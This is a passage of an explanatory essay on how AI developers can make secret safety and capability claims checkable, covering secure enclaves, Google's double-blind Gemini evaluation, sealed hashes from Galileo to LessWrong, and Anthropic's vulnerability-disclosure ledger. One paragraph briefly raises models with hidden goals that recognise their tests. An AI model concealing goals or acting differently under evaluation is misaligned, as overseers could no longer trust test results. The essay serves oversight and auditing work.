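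Secure hardware is faster but requires trust in the companies behind it. A secure enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a protected area of a chip whose memory even the machine's operator cannot read. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains remote attestation, in which the chip sends outsiders a signed report with a hash of the software it has loaded. Before sending any data, they can check that this hash matches that of the program they expected.

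*Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running safety tests inside such enclaves and posting the signed results in a public registry. Users could then check that they were talking to the model that had passed.

### Google's double-blind trial

Google has tried secure hardware on a real model. When an outside tester sends questions through a developer's ordinary interface, the developer can see them, and they may end up in its next model's training data. The tester could avoid this by running the model privately, but developers rarely hand over a model's weights, the numbers that make it up. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) announced a test that required neither the tester to reveal its questions nor the developer to reveal its weights.

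The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. AVERI, a research institute for AI auditing, tested it with questions from a reserve that MLCommons, which publishes AI benchmarks, had never shown to any model. These questions covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran another test with its own questions. The non-profit OpenMined supplied the software used to coordinate the work.

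In the procedure that Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) describe in *Double Blind Evals*, both sides ask the enclave for a signed hash of its software and check it. They send it the model and the questions over encrypted connections, and each side approves the other's code before the enclave runs anything. The enclave then sends the results to the agreed recipient and shuts down.

Code can be a trade secret, so a party may black out parts of what it submits. A program then checks that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. In this trial, Google found it too difficult to rewrite all its code to fit such a list. AVERI therefore could not inspect all the code or have it checked automatically, and accepted the test with that limitation.

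The trial also gave Google an unusual amount of control. An enclave normally protects its users as long as the cloud company and the chip maker do not collude against them. In this trial, Google owned both the model and the cloud, and its services signed and verified the report on what the enclave was running. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that AVERI had to trust Google more as a result. An independent cloud company and verifier would have made the result more convincing.

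Still, the trial was a real advance on an earlier pilot with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the pilot used GPT-2, which was already public, and five rows of a biology dataset as stand-ins for real secrets. The pilot took 28 minutes. Transferring the files and running the test took little more than one minute, and people spent the rest preparing and approving the calculation. Two years later, legal agreements and code review were still the main bottleneck.

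NIST is also working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both sides' data, partly to inform voluntary standards. Google's trial gave the public more evidence that such tests are possible, but no new information about Gemini's safety, because the paper includes no scores.

### Why a machine cannot certify an informal argument

AVERI's staff still had to decrypt Gemini's answers and judge them, because the enclave could protect the questions but could not decide whether an answer was harmful. Judging a safety argument poses the same problem on a larger scale.

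Zero-knowledge proofs and enclaves can both show that a particular program produced a particular output from a particular secret input. This is enough when a program can settle the question. For example, if a secret document contains a mathematical proof in a formal language, a proof checker can verify every step, and a zero-knowledge proof can show that the checker accepted it. Outsiders then have excellent reason to believe the theorem without seeing its proof.

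No such checker exists for the claim that a model is unlikely to have hidden goals. The argument depends on how its author interprets test results, whether earlier models are a fair guide to this one, and which dangers the author failed to consider. Translating it into a formal language would only move the disputed judgements into the starting assumptions. A program could confirm that the conclusion follows from an assumption such as "the model cannot recognise our tests", but not that the assumption is true.

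A developer could instead have an AI model read the secret argument inside an enclave and give a verdict. The hardware could prove which model had read which text, with which instructions, but not that the model was a good judge. The developer could also keep rewriting the argument until the model approved it, and publish only that result. If the judge wrongly accepted 5% of bad arguments, and its mistakes on different versions were independent, a bad argument would have a 64% chance of passing at least once in twenty attempts. Outsiders would need to see a count of all the attempts, just as they need to know how many predictions a forecaster has sealed.

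## Where sealed claims have been used

Scientists were sealing claims long before hash functions existed. In 1610, Galileo turned his telescope on Saturn and saw what looked like three bodies close together. He was not ready to publish, so he sent out a jumble of letters, which he later rearranged into a Latin sentence announcing the discovery. If a rival had published first, Galileo could still have shown that he had not copied the idea.

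The anagram committed Galileo only loosely to one claim, because the same letters can spell more than one sentence. Johannes Kepler tried to solve it and concluded that Galileo had found two moons of Mars. Galileo's actual sentence was also mistaken, since the two companions he thought he had seen beside Saturn were its rings. The anagram proved that he had made an early observation, but not that he had interpreted it correctly.

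### Predictions on LessWrong

On 28 January 2011, the pseudonymous LessWrong user Quirinus_Quirrell published the SHA-1 hash of a prediction in *a sealed prediction*, without revealing what the prediction was about. The user wanted to be able to show later that the prediction had not been obvious, and to strengthen their commitment to write an article about it.

Readers worried first about tampering. Several copied the hash into their comments, because the site marked edited comments with an asterisk but did not mark edited posts. When another user, Val, posted an MD5 hash, a reader copied it for the same reason and recommended a stronger hash function. One of Quirrell's readers expected somebody to break SHA-1 before long and asked for hashes made with other functions, so Quirrell added three. Researchers broke SHA-1 in 2017.

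These precautions dealt with the less likely kinds of cheating. Another reader pointed out that Quirrell never had to mention the prediction again if it turned out to be false, and suggested asking about it from time to time. Nearly eight years later, a commenter noted that Quirrell had still not revealed the text, and could not remember anyone revealing one of the many hashed predictions they had seen. With so many predictions left unopened, a single correct one would be little evidence of skill.

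At least one LessWrong user sealed a claim and later revealed it. While the Harry Potter story was still appearing in instalments, the user sealed a guess that a character in the next chapter would shoot himself and produce a three-way tie. After the user revealed the text, someone else put the chance that it dated from before the chapter at 99%. Very little was at stake, and the next chapter was bound to show whether the guess was right.

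A third user refused to reveal the text behind a hash after events did not go as planned. The user said the text was meant only to prove later that they had thought of something in advance, not to make a prediction, and that they had never promised to reveal it. One reader replied that anything the user said would now look more like filtered evidence.

Both had a point. Someone might seal a policy for a situation that nobody else expects and open it only if the situation arises. This proves that the author considered the situation in advance, though not that the author sealed only one policy for it. But a sealed policy looks the same as a sealed prediction, so readers will suspect a failed prediction unless the author labels the hash at the start. The user agreed to label hashes in future.

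Sealing seems well suited to dangerous ideas about AI. *Is there a convenient way to make “sealed” predictions*, a question on LessWrong, concerns people who say they know how to build artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people across most tasks) but think the idea is too dangerous to publish. If they could easily register the idea, they could claim credit for it later. Replies suggested posting a hash, putting one in a Bitcoin transaction, or mailing oneself a letter and relying on the postmark to prove the date.

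However, no one on LessWrong seems to have opened a sealed prediction or argument about AI risk. Part of the reason may be that if events show an idea for building dangerous AI was right, its author has more reason to keep it secret.

George's web app was meant to make sealing easier, but an early commenter thought the announcement had gone almost unnoticed, and George replied that he had not received much feedback. The app is also poorly suited to sealing hazardous ideas about AI, because it first sends the full text of each claim to OpenAI's automated moderation service and rejects whatever the service flags.

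### Fifteen hashes for Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic has used sealed claims on a much larger scale. When it announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, nearly all the flaws the model had found were still unpatched, so the company could not safely publish most of its evidence for the model's hacking abilities.

Carlini and colleagues offered readers three partial substitutes. They described a few patched flaws in full, including a 17-year-old one in the operating system FreeBSD that let anyone on the internet take complete control of certain servers. They also tested the model by giving it a list of 100 publicly known Linux flaws. It picked 40 that looked exploitable, and more than half of its attempts to write working attacks succeeded. The post explains two of these attacks step by step. Published accounts of such flaws, which the model cited in a few cases, may have helped it.

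The third substitute was a set of 15 hashes made with the SHA-3 function. Seven were of written reports and eight of proofs of concept, which are programs or files that demonstrate an attack.

| What Anthropic said the files described | Number of hashes |
|---|---|
| Attacks on web browsers | 2 |
| A flaw in software that runs virtual machines | 1 |
| Ways for an ordinary user to take full control of a Linux or FreeBSD computer | 6 |
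| A way past a smartphone's lock screen | 1 |
| A way to crash an operating system remotely | 1 |
| Flaws in cryptography libraries | 3 |
| A logic error in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system | 1 |

Carlini and colleagues admitted in a footnote that the hashes proved nothing about what was in the files, which "could be empty". On 7 April, the hashes therefore gave outsiders almost no more reason to believe the claims. The hashes' value depended on Anthropic releasing the files, which would let readers confirm that the company had the reports in April and had not written them after seeing other people's findings.

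Anthropic gave two different conditions for revealing the details of the sealed flaws. On its launch page, it promised to reveal them once a fix was in place. In a post, Carlini and colleagues promised to do so once the disclosure process was complete, and no later than 135 days after Anthropic had reported each flaw to the people responsible for the software. The two promises conflict if a flaw is still unpatched on day 135. The post gave no reporting dates for the sealed flaws, so outsiders could not work out each deadline. For any flaw reported by 7 April, the last possible date was 20 August.

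On 17 July, the text of the post still showed all 15 hashes. One was for a report on a flaw that had become public on the morning of the announcement, although its 135 days may not have run out. It is unclear whether Anthropic has opened any since then.

Some of the flaws may already be public. By November, Anthropic had published details of a flaw in Firecracker, a program that runs virtual machines, and of another that lets an ordinary FreeBSD user take full control of the system. Both fit descriptions in the April post. But the details are in new documents with different hashes, so they can't be used to verify the hashes from April. That requires the exact files from April, which should be easy to publish once the flaws are public.

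A hash dates a document but does not show who or what did the work, so even an opened seal would not show that Mythos Preview had found the flaw. The same question arose over the 17-year-old FreeBSD flaw, which Anthropic had described openly. flyingpenguin's *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick* (2026) questioned whether the new model deserved the credit. Carlini then wrote to the blogger to confirm that he had found the flaw with Mythos Preview, and the blogger revised that part of the post. The blogger had to rely on Carlini's word, and still thought that weaker models could do much the same.

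### The disclosure ledger

Anthropic later built a much better system, a public ledger of hashes of the flaws that Claude models have found in open-source software and that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. By 2 November 2026 the ledger had 7,349 entries.

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains what each hash covers. For every finding, the company fills in a document with a fixed set of fields, including the software project, the exact version and location of the flaw, the discovery date, severity ratings, a technical description and steps to reproduce the problem. Anthropic then removes unnecessary spaces and puts the fields in a standard order, so anyone who later hashes the same information gets the same result.

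The document also contains a separate hash of the proof-of-concept attack program, if there is one. Anthropic can therefore publish the report while keeping the program secret. If it later releases the program, readers can check it against the hash.

The public sees more as a finding moves through the disclosure process:

| Stage | What the ledger shows |
|---|---|
| Before Anthropic tells the maintainer | The hash and a commitment date |
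| After Anthropic sends the report | The status, severity ratings and discovery date as well |
| After the disclosure window closes | The project, type of flaw and identifier, with a link to the details and the original document |
| Withdrawn before opening | The hash and commitment date, crossed out and marked as withdrawn |
| Found to be a duplicate before opening | The hash and commitment date, marked as a duplicate |
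| Withdrawn or found to be a duplicate after opening | The published identifier stays, with the date of the change and sometimes the reason |

Outsiders can check many of these sealed claims against later public records, unlike the LessWrong predictions. In November, Anthropic's dashboard listed just under 100 public records from CVE, the standard catalogue of software flaws. A reader can download the original document for an opened finding, compute its hash and compare it with the one in the ledger. The maintainers also know what Anthropic reported to them and can object if the published account is wrong.

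Keeping withdrawn and duplicate entries visible is useful because mistakes are common at this scale. Three of Anthropic's headline totals fell between October and November, including the number of flaws reported to maintainers. The company explained that many of the reported findings duplicated its other findings, and that it had stopped counting some it had withdrawn. If Anthropic had deleted those entries, outsiders would have had a harder time seeing what had changed.

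### Weak points in the ledger

The commitment dates come from Anthropic's own records, and Anthropic warns that a date can be earlier than the day it computed or first listed the hash. Suppose an outside researcher publicly reports a flaw on 10 October, and on 12 October Anthropic adds an entry for the same flaw with a commitment date of 1 October. The 1 October date may be accurate, but the hash does not prove it, because Anthropic could have written the document on 11 October.

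Outsiders should therefore trust only the first date on which an independent copy of the ledger contains the hash. Anthropic publishes a hash of the whole dataset with each update, so anyone who saved an earlier version can check that it is genuine and look for changes. LessWrong readers did something similar, though less tidily, when they copied Quirrell's hash into their comments. Both methods depend on somebody keeping a copy. A timestamp from an outside service would be more reliable.

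Anthropic's list of fields does not include a random string, which is normally added to a sealed text to stop people from guessing it. The omission probably does little harm here, because an attacker would have to guess a long technical description word for word, and usually the hash of a secret program as well. The risk would be greater for an entry with few fields filled in, since Anthropic leaves a field blank if it did not know the information or chose not to commit to it. Adding a random string to every document would remove the doubt and take almost no effort.

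Anthropic may withdraw an entry because the finding was wrong, because the flaw was already known, or because someone edited the document, which changed its hash. If this happens before the entry is opened, outsiders can count the withdrawal but can't tell an embarrassing false alarm from a corrected typo. A short reason for each withdrawal would help and would seldom reveal anything confidential.

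A smaller gap remains after publication. If Anthropic decides it should not have opened a finding, it can remove the report and the original document while leaving the hash and identifier in place. After that, only people who saved the document can check it.

The ledger reliably shows what Anthropic decided to report, but it is a poor record of everything its models got wrong. Because hashes stay on the ledger, Anthropic cannot seal thousands of guesses and quietly delete the bad ones, but it can discard a bad guess before sealing it. Claude models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws by November, about five times the number of entries in the ledger. Most of those not in the ledger may be waiting for review, and some are surely false alarms.

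### The critics' case

The best early criticism focused on the failures Anthropic had left out. In Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and David Lie thought Anthropic was trying to act responsibly but had shown the public only a "highlight reel". They wanted to know how often Mythos Preview reported flaws that did not exist. Independent researchers had found that similar models could catch nearly every real flaw and still report plausible but nonexistent ones in patched code. Such a model is less useful to an attacker with no expertise, because skilled people have to check its work.

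Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* objected to the claim that the model had found thousands of severe flaws. People had reviewed only 198 of its reports, and Anthropic had extrapolated from those. In 89% of them, the reviewers gave the flaw exactly the same severity rating as Claude had.

If Anthropic had chosen the reports at random, 198 would have been enough to estimate the true rate of agreement at between about 85% and 93%. But Carlini and colleagues explained that they sent the most severe findings to the reviewers first, so the sample may not have represented the rest.

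The later figures largely support the original percentage. By November, outside firms had rated 1,868 findings on the ledger, and they agreed exactly with Claude on 88%. They were within one level of its rating on 98%, the same as in April. However, the average hides a large difference between the levels, which a calculation from Anthropic's published counts shows:

| Claude's rating | Findings | Outside firm gave the same rating |
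|---|---|---|
| Critical | 302 | 170 (56%) |
| High | 1,128 | 1,079 (96%) |
| Medium | 404 | 367 (91%) |
| Low | 34 | 27 (79%) |

Claude's critical ratings were therefore much less reliable than the overall figure suggests. In April, Carlini and colleagues had estimated that Anthropic would have found over a thousand more critical flaws if the results from the 198 reports held. At the November rate, the firms would also rate about 560 of every thousand flaws that Claude rated critical as critical. Most of the others would still be serious, since the firms usually lowered them by only one level. Anthropic says the firms' ratings tend to be lower because they take account of each project's own rules. Tom's Hardware was right to be wary of the extrapolation, but the claim of thousands of severe flaws now looks fairly plausible if "severe" includes those rated high.

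Tom's Hardware was less careful about Linux, reporting that Mythos Preview could not exploit any of the flaws it had found in the kernel. This was true of attacks over a network, but Carlini and colleagues also described nearly a dozen cases in which the model combined flaws to give an ordinary user full control of the machine. Four of the 15 hashes covered files about such attacks, so a sceptical reader in April could not examine the evidence that would have answered the objection. By November, the dashboard listed two public Linux flaws that can give an ordinary user such control, but it did not link them to the April hashes.

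### Objections that remain

Schneier and Lie also doubted that Anthropic's examples were representative. AI models do best on software that resembles their training data, such as popular open-source projects, and may do worse on medical devices, industrial equipment or regional banking systems. They worried that an attacker who knew one of those fields well could make up for the model's weakness, while Anthropic's engineers would lack the knowledge to find the same flaws first.

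The ledger cannot settle this because it covers only open-source software. A few entries come close to the neglected fields, including one on open62541, a library that industrial machines use to communicate, and one on DHIS2, which many countries use to manage health data. These entries show that Claude models can find flaws in such software, but not how often the models fail to do so or how they would perform on private code.

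It is also hard to tell how much of the credit belongs to Mythos Preview. According to Schneier on Security, the security company Aisle reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller models that were already available. This weakens the case that the new model was unusually dangerous, although finding a flaw is easier when someone has already published where to look. The ledger does not help much, because Anthropic's totals combine findings from Mythos Preview with those from its other models, and the sealed documents have no field for the model's name, though one would be simple to add. Direct tests of the model, like those the UK AI Security Institute ran in April and May, are a better way to compare it with others.

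The ledger partly resolves the question about false alarms. The outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the 6,376 findings they had reviewed by November, which is strong evidence that most of the findings Anthropic chose for review were real. Anthropic selected and engaged the firms, which is a reason for some caution, but maintainers also see the reports and would probably complain if many of the flaws were invented.

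The 94.2% includes flaws that somebody had already reported and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix, for example because normal use of the software never reaches the faulty code. Anthropic acknowledges that the number of patches is a more reliable measure of impact, though a slow one. Maintainers had patched only about one in eight of the reported flaws, but the others were not necessarily false, because many maintainers have more reports than they can handle.

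Human checking has also become less complete. In April, Carlini and colleagues said that contractors checked every report before Anthropic sent it, and promised to announce any change in advance. By November, Anthropic had sent 63% of its reports without having the outside firms check them, sometimes at a maintainer's request. Anthropic warns that these reports may contain false alarms, and the 94.2% figure does not cover them.

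Schneier and Lie had asked what share of the flaws in the model's unfiltered output are real, and this is still unknown. The firms had reviewed only 17% of the 37,966 possible flaws, and Anthropic gives priority to those that look most serious. The share of all findings that are real would be 16% if every unreviewed one were false and 99% if every unreviewed one were real. The true share is presumably well inside that range, but the published numbers are not enough to narrow it further.

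If someone independent drew 400 of the possible flaws at random and had them checked, the share found to be real would probably be within five percentage points of the true share for the whole list. Anthropic could publish that number without identifying any unpatched flaw. It could also seal the full list before the draw, so that nobody could remove the doubtful flaws afterwards.
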